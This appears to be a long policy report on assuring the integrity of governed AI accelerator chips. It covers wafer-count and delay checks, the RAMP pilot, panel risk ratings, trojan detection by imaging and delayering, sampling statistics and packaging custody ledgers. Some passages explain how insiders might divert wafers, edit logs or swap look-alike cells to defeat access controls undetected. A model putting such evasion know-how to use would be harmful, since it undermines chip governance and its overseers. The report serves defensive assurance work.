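Most delays will be harmless. Even if the reviewer flags only the longest one in 1,000 waits at each step, an untouched batch with 800 steps will produce 0.8 flags on average (800 × 0.001), and ten batches will produce about eight. The reviewer can estimate this false alarm rate from past production, but estimating how many real attacks the check would miss is much harder because foundries have no collection of known attacks to test it on. A careful attacker would also try to finish within a normal wait.

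Now suppose an insider secretly adds a 26th wafer and takes it home. The simplest check is a balance:

wafers started = wafers shipped + wafers scrapped + wafers kept for engineering

The insider can satisfy this equation by leaving the extra wafer out of every term, but keeping it out of the machine logs is harder. The lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, log each wafer they expose with each mask, and a working wafer needs an exposure with every mask. If the logs show 26 wafers and the other records account for only 25, one is unaccounted for. The insider might give the extra wafer another wafer's identification number, but that number would then appear twice at every layer. Foundries sometimes strip and repeat a faulty exposure, but they would have no reason to do so at every layer of one wafer.

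One dishonest employee would struggle to alter the records of dozens of machines consistently. But foundry managers who wanted to overproduce could edit all the records before handing them over, so the reviewer would need direct access to the raw logs to rule this out. The wafer balance also covers wafers only until they leave the foundry, so the reviewer cannot use it to check a test house's count of good dies.

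### What the RAMP pilot found

The department tried the method in a program called Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes (RAMP), with Microsoft as the lead contractor. Coleman describes RAMP as the department's most significant investment in piloting MQA. The pilot used three real defense designs. BAE supplied a microprocessor for spacecraft and a chip combining analog and digital circuits, and Raytheon supplied a digital transceiver. Intel made two of the designs on its Intel 16 process, and GlobalFoundries made the third on its 12 nm process. Design work began in November 2021, the finished layouts went to the foundries in December 2022, and the wafers were complete in May 2023.

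The pilot tested only the requirements for Level 1. Both design teams and both foundries delivered the data the department asked for. Companies already recorded all of this data, except the country of origin, during ordinary design and production, but they had to do extra work to collect and format it. This is good evidence that the method can fit into a commercial production line.

There is less evidence that it can catch an attack. The review of the design data found previously undetected inconsistencies, gaps and vulnerabilities, but Coleman does not describe them or suggest that any were deliberate. Reviewers were still evaluating the manufacturing data when the panel reported in August 2023, so the pilot had not yet shown whether checks on delays and wafer counts work in practice. The panel heard from two "red teams," groups that look for weaknesses by thinking like an attacker, but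 it did not publish what would have been the most useful result, a figure for how many planted changes the reviewers would have found.

The reviewers also had trouble with the volume of data. Companies sent it in different formats, and people had to analyze most of it by hand. Reviewers usually looked at one mitigation at a time, although the best clues might come from combining several. For example, a block that appears on the chip's floor plan but has no matching test file deserves a closer look. Finding such mismatches across a large chip requires software that the pilot did not have. A concern raised months after production can also force a program to choose between an expensive delay and using a chip it doubts.

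The hardest problem was getting permission to see the data. Licenses for circuit blocks restricted some files to named individuals, and some makers of design software required nondisclosure agreements before reviewers could view what their tools had produced. The panel doubted that this approach would scale beyond a pilot. According to an NDIA working group, the department has little bargaining power because it accounts for less than 1% of semiconductor consumption. The group recommended that programs buy products on ordinary commercial terms after someone has evaluated them for trustworthiness. This would be less demanding for manufacturers than handing over production data, but evaluating a few samples provides little evidence about a batch made a year later.

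The pilot left out packaging, Levels 2 and 3, and ordinary commercial products. All three omissions matter for AI accelerators, which are commercial products that depend on advanced packaging. The two foundries that took part did not include TSMC, whose data would matter most.

### A GPS receiver finished after manufacture

MQA grew out of an earlier effort to build a new military GPS receiver. Ordinary GPS signals are easy to jam or imitate, so the military has a stronger, encrypted signal called M-Code. The department wanted a small, low-power M-Code receiver, but the receiver's custom chip needed a more advanced process than any accredited foundry offered. Studies by the program and its contractors found no workable alternative.

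The department's instruction required an accredited supplier for custom chips, and senior officials refused to waive it. The program responded by analyzing the threats and the safeguards it could apply at a commercial foundry. It consulted the JFAC and Sandia National Laboratories, among others, and the department eventually approved the plan as a pilot. More than 80% of the program's approach overlaps with the later draft requirements for Level 1.

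US arms export rules were the other obstacle, because they restrict foreign nationals' access to military chip designs. The program argued that a chip should not count as military if its designers left out the military functions and the program loaded them after manufacture, so that the factory never saw them. In August 2019 the State Department clarified that the munitions restrictions do not apply to a chip while all of its defense-specific programmable elements are unprogrammed. It later ruled that the contractors' GPS chips qualified. Opening this route to a commercial foundry took more than two years.

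The case shows how a program can get access to better technology, but not yet that the finished chips are sound. In 2023 the chips were still in design and verification. Government reviewers could not fully rebuild and check the designs, because nondisclosure agreements and disputes over data rights kept some critical licensed blocks out of the design files that contractors delivered.

Governed AI chips could use part of this approach. If a foundry never handles the identity keys, nobody there can copy them, and a stolen wafer contains no working identities. However, the foundry still makes the circuits that store the keys and check the first code the chip runs, so an insider could weaken those circuits before the keys are loaded. Finishing the chip elsewhere therefore keeps secrets from the foundry much better than it prevents tampering there. It also makes the site that loads the sensitive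 functions a more valuable target.

### The Air Force panel's ratings

Victoria Coleman, the Air Force's chief scientist, led the independent review that Congress had ordered. Her panel had 27 members, including experts from the NSA, Sandia, Stanford, Intel, Qualcomm, IBM, Raytheon and the design software company Synopsys. They met four times, heard classified and unclassified briefings, and reached a consensus. They rated the risk to a custom chip at every stage of its life, given the safeguards available at the time.

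| Stage | Risk to integrity | Risk to confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Setting requirements | Depends on program | Depends on program |
| Design | High | Depends on program |
| Design verification | Medium-high | Depends on program |
| Mask making | Medium-low | Low |
| Wafer fabrication | Medium-low | Low |
| Packaging | High | Medium-high |
| Testing finished silicon | High | Medium-high |
| Configuration and programming | High | Depends on program |
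| Integration into a system | Depends on program | Depends on program |
| Operation and maintenance | Depends on program | Depends on program |

"Depends on program" means that the likelihood of an attack depends more on the department's decisions than on the stage itself. For example, a program that gives hundreds of contractors access to a design exposes it more than one that gives access to ten.

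The low ratings for masks and wafers are the most surprising result, given that the department had spent two decades trying to secure foundries. Coleman's panel argued that it would be extremely difficult for an attacker to change an advanced chip or its manufacturing process unnoticed at these stages. The integrity rating is medium-low rather than low because a successful attack would still have severe consequences. The panel advised the department to spend its money on design, packaging, testing and configuration, where the risk is greater and the department has more influence over its suppliers.

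Readers cannot fully check these ratings because the panel gave no count of past attacks and some of its evidence was classified. Several members worked for companies that make chips or sell design software, so they knew the commercial safeguards well but also had an interest in the department accepting them. The review focused on modern digital custom chips. A foundry under pressure from its own government might also deserve a worse rating than one facing a single corrupt employee. Even so, the ranking makes sense for a governed AI chip, because changing a circuit on a finished mask takes rare skill, while a person who loads keys already has the access needed to misuse them.

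The ratings also show a weakness in the RAMP pilot. It covered design, which the panel considered high-risk, and wafer fabrication, which is relatively safe. It left out packaging, final testing and configuration, all of which received a high integrity rating.

### Why the panel wanted both methods

The panel objected to the name "quantifiable assurance," writing that "assurance cannot be measured or quantified" and that the label caused needless confusion. It defined risk as the combination of an event's likelihood and the loss it would cause. The likelihood of an attack depends on the attacker's skill, the value of the target, the weaknesses available, the time to exploit them and the consequences of being caught. None of these can be determined from a foundry's logs. The RAMP reviewers did not try to estimate them and treated all threats as equally risky.

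Individual checks can still produce useful numbers, such as the length of a delay or a count of wafers, but the panel ruled out combining them into a score for the whole chip. It instead recommended an "assurance case", a written argument that states a claim about the chip, the evidence for it and the assumptions behind it, so that an outsider can challenge each part. For a governed AI chip, one claim might be that no private key left the provisioning site. This would assume, among other things, that everyone with administrator access to the equipment that handled the keys was honest.

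The panel called the choice between accreditation and MQA a false dichotomy, because each method fills a gap in the other. Accreditation relies on people and is mainly useful for keeping secrets. In the panel's view, it assumes, without checking, that good commercial practice protects integrity. Assessors may find it "reasonable to assume (but impossible to prove)" that cleared employees have not sabotaged production. MQA can test that assumption against records from the machines. But it cannot satisfy a law that forbids foreign nationals or uncleared people from seeing a design.

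That argument is persuasive, although the panel overlooked DMEA's accredited design, packaging and test sites when it said the trusted foundry approach covers only fabrication. The panel's more practical point was that the right mix of controls on people and analysis of records depends on the factory. An old plant with little automation has few records worth analyzing, so controls on its people matter more. At an advanced foundry, where machines do most of the work and record it, the panel thought extra controls on people would be expensive and add little.

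The panel proposed combining the methods through overlays, which are extra security steps added to an ordinary commercial production line. One would add MQA's integrity checks, another would restrict a design to US persons under export rules, and a third would protect classified information. A program would choose the overlays it needed, and independent assessors would check that the supplier followed them. The overlay for export-controlled work could include a set procedure for scrapped wafers, which would make it harder for someone to take good parts home as scrap.

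Each company would decide which overlays to sell, and the panel hoped that standard requirements would attract suppliers in Europe, Japan and Taiwan as well as the United States. It warned that overlays are difficult to design and found no credible estimate of what the classified overlay would cost. An overlay for packaging AI chips or installing their keys would fit the same scheme, but someone would have to write its requirements from scratch.

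### The rules since 2025

The Department of Defense's June 2025 instruction, DoDI 5200.50, calls the alternative to accredited suppliers "evidence-based assurance" and does not use the term "quantifiable." The evidence it lists includes a plan for managing licensed circuit blocks and steps against counterfeits. The instruction also describes accreditation as based on evidence about a supplier's people and processes, so the two approaches have largely merged in written policy.

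The instruction does not specify which production data a program must collect, how much evidence is enough or who must review it independently. It assigns DMEA to set the procedures and criteria for evidence-based assurance, in coordination with the department's research and engineering office. DMEA, which accredits suppliers, therefore also helps decide when a program can rely on evidence instead of accreditation. This could produce consistent rules, but much depends on whether DMEA can assess data from an advanced foundry as well as it assesses sites and staff.

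On August 25, 2026, more than five years after the Section 224 deadline, the NSA listed two reports with more detailed advice on custom chips, or ASICs. According to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*, one is a threat catalog that divides the ways an adversary could compromise a chip into 18 categories. These include attacks through design requirements, computer systems and design software. The other report gives best practices for Level 1. *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats* (Jamison, 2026) describes it as the first of three planned publications, so guidance for more critical chips is still to come.

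According to Rambus, the Level 1 report still starts with the existing rule on accredited suppliers. Programs should add checks on any work done by unaccredited suppliers. Each program decides which threats matter most and chooses from the report's mitigations. This applies the panel's idea of combining the methods, with accreditation as the default and evidence covering the stages outside the accredited network.

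An AI accelerator falls largely outside this guidance, even if its designer chose to follow it. A governed AI chip depends on packaging with several dies, 3D packaging, firmware and confidentiality. The Level 1 report mainly covers packages with a single die, although some of its advice may still apply to multi-die and 3D packages. It excludes the firmware that runs on the chip and generally treats confidentiality as a separate security matter.

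The NSA has gone further for field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which are chips that customers configure after manufacture. *DoD Microelectronics* (2024), the NSA's Level 1 guide for FPGAs, covers threats in system assembly, keying and provisioning, among others. It would be a better starting point than the ASIC guidance for protecting an AI chip's keys, but it is meant for defense programs that want their own devices to be secure, not for a seller whose customer may want the controls to fail.

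## Testing and imaging finished chips

Quantifiable assurance relies on production data from the company under review. An independent laboratory can avoid much of that dependence by examining the finished chip, but it needs something to compare the chip with. It can use a reference design (the layout file the designer approved) or a reference chip that someone has already checked, which engineers often call a "golden" chip.

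Neither reference is completely safe, because the approved layout may already contain an intruder's change, and a reference chip from the same batch may contain the same hidden change as the others. Laboratories can deal with this by recording one chip's electrical behavior, taking that chip apart to compare it with the design, and using the recording as the reference for the rest. But this still requires the layout, which for an AI chip is one of the most valuable files the designer owns.

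| Method | Reference needed | What it can detect | Does the chip survive? | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical test | Specification and expected outputs | Defects, wrong parts, unlocked settings, changes in tested behavior | Yes | Seconds to minutes; cheap enough for every chip |
| Side-channel comparison | Reference chip or its recorded profile | Changes that affect power use, emissions or timing | Yes | More equipment and analysis, but much cheaper than detailed imaging |
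| X-ray imaging | Layout or reference chip | Packaging faults at coarse resolution, circuit changes at fine resolution | Yes at coarse resolution, seldom at fine | Hours or days for a microscopic region at fine resolution; the sharpest images need a particle accelerator |
| Delayering and electron microscopy | Layout or reference chip | Added, missing or replaced parts of the circuit | No | Days for one or two square millimeters; expensive equipment and skilled staff |

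### Electrical and side-channel tests

In an electrical test, the tester feeds known inputs into a chip and compares the outputs with those the design should produce. Manufacturers already do this at wafer test and final test, and an independent laboratory could repeat it on much of a shipment without damaging the chips. With a governed chip, the tester could present an expired license and see whether the chip slows down, or load unsigned firmware and see whether the chip runs it. These tests would catch an engineering sample with unlocked security settings.

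Testing a finished chip would probably not catch a hardware trojan that stays inactive until it receives a secret input. If the input is a 64-bit number, there are 2^64 possibilities, or about 18 billion billion. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

In side-channel comparison, the tester runs the same program on the suspect chip and the reference chip and compares physical traces such as power consumption, electromagnetic emissions and timing. Extra circuitry may draw a little current even while inactive, so this method has some chance of revealing a trojan whose trigger nobody knows. However, ordinary manufacturing variation also affects power and timing, and it could easily hide a change to a few dozen transistors among 80 billion.

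Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, recommend both kinds of test as a routine supplement to physical inspection because they cost little by comparison. In practice, laboratories often use side-channel analysis only when they already suspect a part, according to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026).

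### Infrared and X-ray imaging

Because silicon is transparent to infrared light, Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, was able to photograph chips through their backs with a lightly modified digital camera while they were still mounted in a product. The method is cheap and does not damage the chip, but it works only with certain packages. The light's wavelength is about a micrometer, so the images can show how the larger blocks are arranged but not the individual transistors.

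X-rays have much shorter wavelengths and can produce a three-dimensional image, as in a hospital CT scan, but scanning in finer detail means covering a smaller area. Commercial X-ray scanners typically resolve features of 300 nanometers to 1 micrometer (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026, *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*). That resolution is good enough to find a misplaced die or a broken connection in a package, but far too coarse for modern logic circuits.

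Fonseca and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology built a sharper laboratory X-ray scanner. It scanned a region of about 1,200 cubic micrometers in just over 10 hours, at a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometers, compared with about 240 hours for their previous detector. At the new speed, one square millimeter of the same circuit would still take more than three years. The group estimates that it could have produced a comparable image of the region in under two hours, which would reduce the time for a square millimeter to somewhat more than seven months. The chip was also easy to image because it was made on an old 130 nm process. The researchers still had to thin it to a few micrometers on each side of the transistors, so preparing a chip for an X-ray scan can damage it.

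The sharpest images come from synchrotrons, particle accelerators that produce very intense X-rays. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports a resolution of 4 nanometers, fine enough to show individual transistors in a state-of-the-art chip. The sample was less than 5 micrometers wide, and the researchers had to cut it out of the chip with an ion beam. Data collection took 40 hours, though Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that an upgrade to the synchrotron could in theory shorten this to one hour.

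X-ray imaging doesn't always require such a small sample. The same institute has imaged part of a flat 16 nm chip at a resolution of 18.9 nanometers without cutting out a separate piece. *Upscaling X-ray nanoimaging to macroscopic specimens* cites an experiment that resolved copper features at 18 nanometers through 300 micrometers of silicon. So a synchrotron might one day check a small, critical part of an intact die, such as the root of trust. Synchrotrons could not check every chip in a shipment, because there are few of them and many scientists compete to use them.

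### Taking a chip apart

To examine a larger area in detail, laboratories destroy the chip. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on reverse engineering hardware, describes the usual steps. Technicians remove the package with acid or a milling machine, then strip the die one layer at a time with chemicals, ion beams or polishing. They photograph each layer with a scanning electron microscope (SEM), and software joins thousands of small images into a map of that layer. Analysts can then trace the wires from layer to layer and reconstruct the whole circuit.

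Imaging time depends heavily on the microscope settings. The University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) reports that imaging one layer of a chip 1.5 millimeters square, made on a 130 nm process, takes minutes with a quick scan and more than 30 days with the slowest combination of magnification, image size and exposure. The analyst has to choose settings just fine enough to show a change without knowing in advance what the change is.

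An inspector who has the layout file can skip most of this work. The file lists the position of every standard cell, a small ready-made block that performs one logical operation or stores one bit. The inspector needs to image only the bottom layer, where the cells are, and check each cell against its label in the file. However, the inspector would miss a change made only in the wiring above.

### Forty hidden changes

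The best public test of this shortcut dates from 2023, when Puschner, Moos and colleagues compared four real chips with their design files in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. Moos had designed the chips during his doctoral research and had them manufactured on four processes, from 90 nm to 28 nm. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains that the group could not add trojans to finished chips, so the "red team" edited the design files instead. The inspector has to find where the chip and the file differ, whichever one was changed.

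The red team made ten changes to each chip's design file at random positions. In four of them, the chip had a working cell where the edited file showed only filler, as if an attacker had added a cell in an empty space. In the other six, the chip and the file had different working cells. The blue team, which did not know where the changes were, milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the cells. Its software searched the filler areas for electrical contacts, which filler cells do not have, and compared each working cell with a typical example of the same type.

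| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in the examined area | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Software time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

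The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among about 3.4 million cells. Dust caused some of the false alarms, and on the 28 nm chip a single speck or hair could hide a whole row of cells. The result is impressive for a university laboratory working outside a clean room. It is good evidence that an inspector can find added circuitry, because any cells an attacker adds have to go somewhere visible.

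All three missed changes were on the newest process, which makes them more worrying. Six replacements are too few to estimate the miss rate reliably, and even a large sample of random replacements would not show how the method performs against an attacker who picks cells that look alike.

Size is another problem, because the largest AI processor dies measure around 800 square millimeters. At the speed of the 28 nm scan, one microscope would need almost three and a half years to image a single layer of one die, and smaller cells would require finer images. Faster microscopes designed for chips would help. An inspector could also image only the root of trust and the licensing circuits, which occupy a tiny part of the die. This would take hours or days but would miss a circuit elsewhere on the chip that bypassed them.

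### Cells that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the same images in 2026 to find out why detection had become harder. They reduced each cell to the positions of its electrical contacts and averaged many examples to remove noise. On the original test, their method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the first study missed. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip but rose from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65 nm chip, where the software misidentified bright specks as contacts. The researchers suggest combining the two methods because the methods fail for different reasons.

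They then compared every pair of cell types that an attacker could swap without disturbing the layout. In all four sets, some cells with different functions looked identical or nearly identical. The 28 nm set had five pairs with identical contact patterns, the 90 nm and 40 nm sets had one each, and the 65 nm set had none. Most of the close matches were a cell and its logical opposite, which outputs a one where the other outputs a zero. In a simulated design, a few such swaps were enough to defeat a small processor's access controls.

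Sharper photographs would not solve this, because the cells have the same visible structure. Some microscope techniques can reveal differences in the chemical treatment of the silicon, but using them over a whole die would be slow and costly. It would be much cheaper for the designer to leave the look-alike cells out of the design, so that any replacement would look different from the original. When Dorschel and colleagues tried this with the 28 nm design, the chip's area increased by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. A company that wants outsiders to verify its governed chips could adopt this rule before production at almost no cost. The rule would not stop a foundry from altering the silicon in ways other than swapping cells.

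### Newer processes and packages with several dies

The smallest process in these experiments is several generations older than those used for leading AI chips. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to become harder to tell apart as they shrink, although they base this on a single 28 nm set. Karadağ and colleagues also describe a major gap between the processes researchers study and those industry uses. They could reproduce key results from only 4% of the papers they reviewed, largely because few research groups had released their tools or data.

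Recent projects are slowly narrowing the gap. Lippmann, Baehr and colleagues (2025) describe RESEC, a project to develop a complete reverse-engineering process for chips at 40 nm and below. Maitra, Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *DEEP-LENS*, trained a machine-learning model to turn noisy microscope images into clean layouts and reported over 91% accuracy in detecting altered shapes. Their images covered a patch 156 micrometers square, or about 0.2% of one small chip. Even a 1% false-alarm rate on a large processor with 100 million cells would leave analysts with a million cells to review.

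Packages with several dies take extra work to examine. A laboratory has to mill off the lid, then separate and examine the processor dies, the memory stacks and the interposer (the thin layer of wiring beneath them). It also needs a reference for each part, and the references belong to different companies.

*ChipletQuake* (2025) proposes a way to check a multi-die package without opening it. A small circuit on one die measures the electrical impedance of the power network it shares with its neighbors. Altering a neighboring die or the interposer changes that impedance. The researchers detected a hardware trojan and a tampered interposer with no extra hardware. The owner could repeat the check throughout the chip's life, which a destructive test does not allow. But the result is trustworthy only if the measuring die and the baseline are.

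### How many chips to test

Because the most informative tests destroy the chip, an inspector can apply them only to a sample. Suppose that a fraction p of a large batch is altered and the inspector picks chips at random. Each chip has a probability of 1 − p of being sound. If the inspector picks n chips, the probability that they are all sound is (1 − p)^n. With a perfectly accurate test, the probability of finding at least one altered chip is therefore

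1 − (1 − p)^n

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, the inspector needs (1 − p)^n to be no more than 0.05, where p is the fraction of chips altered and n is the number tested. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The inspector must therefore test 299 chips if 1% are altered, or 2,995 if 0.1% are. When p is small, n is about 3/p.

Now suppose that 1,000 of a million chips, or 0.1%, have been altered. The inspector must destroy 2,995 chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If each test takes as long as it did for the 28 nm chip in the Puschner study, with 36 hours of microscope time and 4 hours of computing, one laboratory working on one chip at a time would need nearly 14 years. This estimate is for chips with an area of only about one square millimeter.

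Sampling is much more likely to catch an attacker who alters a large share of the chips. If the attacker tampers with 100,000 of the million chips, or 10%, 29 tests would give a 95% chance of discovery. A change to the masks would affect nearly every chip made with them, so one perfectly accurate test would be enough. Sampling therefore works best against a change to a whole production run and worst against someone who tampers with a few chips for a particular customer.

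**Missed detections and false alarms.** Real tests miss some altered chips. If a test recognizes an altered chip with probability d, the chance of finding at least one becomes 1 − (1 − pd)^n. With d at 50%, testing the 2,995 chips in the example would find an altered chip only 78% of the time, and the inspector would need to test 5,990 to get back to 95%. This assumes that misses are independent. If an attacker has exchanged two cells that look identical, the test will miss the change in every chip, and a larger sample won't help. At 91 false alarms per chip, as in the improved 28 nm analysis, 2,995 chips would also produce more than 270,000 suspicious cells for people to review.

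**Non-random samples.** The formula fails if the manufacturer chooses the chips, since it can hand over good ones, or if the inspector samples only from convenient warehouses while the altered chips go straight to one buyer. Suppose all 1,000 altered chips are in one shipment of 10,000. An inspector who knows which shipment to suspect needs only 29 tests, because 10% of its chips are altered. Without that knowledge, the inspector would have to test 29 chips from each of the 100 shipments. That is 2,900 tests, almost as many as a random sample of the whole batch would require.

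A sample shows only what the batch was like when the inspector drew it. If the laboratory takes bare dies from the foundry, a worker at the packaging company can still substitute other dies afterward. Drawing the sample after provisioning covers more of the supply chain, but each test then destroys a complete accelerator, including its memory. Imaging also cannot show whether someone has copied a key, no matter when the inspector draws the sample.

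## Accrediting packaging and assembly sites

Preventing swaps at a packaging plant depends on how the plant controls its parts. Packaging plants handle dies one at a time and combine them with parts from several other companies, which gives a dishonest worker many opportunities to swap something. Coleman's panel rated the risk to integrity at these plants as high.

### The plants that package AI chips in 2026

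TSMC does most of this work, largely in Taiwan. NDTV's *As AI Pushes Growth Of Semiconductors, Chip Packaging Gets Competitive* reports that TSMC dominates CoWoS packaging, which NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom and several cloud companies use for their AI chips. TSMC's newer packaging sites include AP7 in Chiayi and AP8, a converted LCD factory. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) describes AP8 as a CoWoS plant and AP7 as the largest site for SoIC, which stacks dies directly on each other. TrendForce's *TSMC Speeds Advanced Packaging* (2025) reports that TSMC planned to start production in one part of AP7 in 2026 and another in 2027.

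Demand exceeds what TSMC can package, so the work is spreading to other companies. An industry executive told NDTV that NVIDIA is providing billions of dollars to expand CoWoS capacity at SPIL, a unit of Taiwan's ASE. Powertech, another Taiwanese company, is working with AMD and Broadcom on packaging that uses large rectangular panels instead of round wafers. Intel's plant in Malaysia has reportedly helped with the later steps for customers it shares with TSMC, according to UDN's Taiwanese news report *台積電 CoWoS 產能擴產仍無法跟上 AI 需求 訂單外溢非台積電陣營*.

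Most American packaging capacity is still under construction. SemiMedia reports that most of the chips TSMC makes in Arizona for customers such as NVIDIA are still shipped to Taiwan for packaging. Amkor, a US packaging company, expects to start production at its new Arizona plant in early 2028. In June 2026, Amkor signed a ten-year agreement with TSMC to expand packaging and testing in the United States, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026). TSMC also plans two packaging plants of its own in Arizona.

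By 2028, an accelerator could go through several American sites before it is complete. GlobalFoundries plans to make interposers for TSMC at its accredited plant in Malta, New York, from the first half of 2028 (Tom's Hardware, *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US*). Under the division of work reported in DQ India's *TSMC reportedly fast-tracks US packaging plants for 2H26 construction, 2028 production*, TSMC would then mount the dies on the interposer and Amkor would attach the result to its base. Each transfer between companies is an opportunity to swap or divert parts, but it also lets both companies count the same parts independently.

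### From tested die to finished component

In a typical CoWoS process, the packaging plant receives processor wafers, a map of the dies that passed wafer test, and memory stacks from another supplier. A machine saws each wafer into dies while sticky tape holds them in place, and a second machine picks up the good dies and leaves the rejects on the tape.

The plant bonds the good dies and the memory stacks to the interposer. It then attaches this assembly to the substrate, a larger base that connects it to the circuit board, and usually adds a lid or a metal frame. After the final test, the plant sends the good units to a board assembler and scraps the failures. Tom's Hardware notes that interposers are generally custom-made for a particular processor. This helps an auditor, because the number of interposers limits how many packages anyone can build.

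Intel's alternative, EMIB, replaces the full interposer with small silicon bridges. *Intel Agilex Direct Radio Frequency Multi Chip Package with Embedded Multi-Die Interconnect* (Poonjolai, Jayavelmurugan and colleagues, 2023) explains that the substrate maker glues each bridge into a cavity and covers it with further layers before the processor dies arrive. The substrate therefore reaches the packaging line with silicon already hidden inside it, so an accreditor would have to treat the substrate maker as a chip supplier too.

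The table lists the main risks at each step, from the packaging plant's receiving dock to the finished server.

| Step | What could go wrong | Controls | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving dies and memory | Someone swaps or removes parts on the way | Numbered seals; identity checks on arrival | A part that the sender swapped before sealing the box |
| Mounting on the interposer | A worker loads a rejected or foreign die and keeps a good one | Separate locked storage; two-person handling; machine logs and die identity checks | A swap by workers who cooperate and can also edit the logs |
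| Attaching to the substrate | The substrate contains an added part or an altered bridge | Supplier records; package X-rays | A changed circuit inside a part of the right size and shape |
| Final test | An operator reports a good unit as a failure or passes an unapproved one | Raw test logs sent straight to the designer; a second test of some failures | A fault that the test program does not look for |
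| Shipment | Finished units go to another buyer | Serial numbers; sealed transfer; confirmation from the receiving site | Diversion by the approved buyer |
| Board assembly | Someone fits a used or substitute chip, adds a part, or keeps units reported as damaged | Another identity check; board inspection; witnessed scrap destruction | A substitute that copies a genuine chip's identity |
| Server assembly and repair | Someone removes a board or exchanges it during a repair | Matched board and server serial numbers; custody records for returned parts | An exchange after the server has left the factory |

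Two-person handling is most useful where people carry parts by hand, such as at the receiving dock, in the scrap room and at repair benches. On an automated line, someone who can edit the wafer map may be more dangerous than someone who can reach the dies. If the person editing the map marks ten good dies as rejects, the machine will leave them on the tape, and they will go to the scrap room without anyone touching them. The plant should check the map against a copy sent directly by the test site and restrict changes to it as strictly as access to the dies.

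Die identity checks need a record that follows each part. SEMI, a trade association for chip manufacturing, says the E142 standard can trace a single device and link a finished product's parts list to the deliveries the parts came from. SEMI also started work on a standard for recording custody between companies, but decided to build consensus with the industry and other standards bodies first. Plants are therefore better equipped to trace a die internally than between companies. Multi-die packages are also pushing the industry toward digital certificates of authenticity, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market*.

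Package X-rays are quick enough to use on many finished units and can show a missing memory stack or an extra component. They cannot distinguish an approved processor from a reject of the same design, so identity checks are still needed.

### Boards and servers

Foxconn, Wistron and other contract manufacturers solder the finished component onto a circuit board alongside power regulators, connectors and other chips, then install the boards in servers with processors, networking and cooling.

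These companies cannot easily change the circuits inside the sealed package, but they control what surrounds it and could add a part that might interfere with the chip's power or communications. They also handle units that fail after assembly. A worker who reports ten working boards as damaged could remove ten complete accelerators, which are far more useful to a smuggler than ten bare dies.

Chesebrough lists board integration among the supply-chain threats that trusted suppliers reduce. However, DMEA accredits services only through packaging and test, and the "assembly" in its packaging category means putting dies into packages. Securing the boards would therefore require a different standard.

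One possibility is IPC-1791, a standard from an electronics industry association. The standard, IPC's *Trusted Electronic Designer, Fabricator and Assembler Requirements* (2025), sets minimum requirements for companies that design, make and assemble circuit boards or cables, covering quality, supply-chain risk management, security and chain of custody. The contents list of an earlier edition (IPC, 2020) includes personnel security, physical protection, traceability records, serial numbers and the destruction of scrap. These match most of the board controls in the table. A government could require the standard for governed chips without asking DMEA to expand its program, but it would then need someone to reconcile the records kept under the two schemes.

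### A ledger for 1,500 dies

Suppose a foundry makes 25 wafers with 60 dies each, or 1,500 dies. At wafer test, 1,200 pass and 300 fail. The packaging plant puts each good die in its own package with eight memory stacks. At final test, 1,180 packages pass and 20 fail. (Many real accelerators have two processor dies, which would double the die count for each package but leave the method unchanged.)

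| Record | Who keeps it | What it shows | What it must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer shipment | Foundry | 25 wafers with 1,500 dies | Packaging plant's receipt |
| Wafer map | Foundry | 1,200 good dies and 300 rejects | Dies picked up and dies left on the tape |
| Mounting log | Packaging plant | 1,200 dies mounted | Good dies on the map |
| Parts inventory | Packaging plant | 9,600 memory stacks, 1,200 interposers and 1,200 substrates used | Suppliers' deliveries minus remaining stock |
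| Final test log | Packaging plant or test house | 1,180 passes and 20 failures | Mounting log |
| Shipping record | Packaging plant | 1,180 packages sent | Board assembler's receipt |
| Destruction record | Independent witness | 300 dies and 20 packages destroyed | Rejects on the wafer map and in the final test log |

The basic balance is

1,180 packages shipped + 20 packages destroyed + 300 dies destroyed = 1,500 dies received

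This equation catches a simple theft, but an insider can satisfy it by replacing one die with another, so the auditor also needs to match each die's identity across the records. If the map lists die 17 on wafer 6 as good, the mounting log should show which package it went into, and the final test log should show whether that package passed. Rejects are harder to trace because a badly damaged die may not power up, which makes its electronic identity unreadable, but the auditor can identify it by its position on the wafer.

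The sticky tape makes this easier. After the machine removes the good dies, each tape holds an average of 12 rejects and 48 gaps. A witness can photograph all 25 tapes, compare the gaps with the maps, and then watch the plant destroy each tape with the rejects still attached. This is better than counting loose dies in a bin, where one broken die can look like two and a blank piece of silicon can replace a stolen die.

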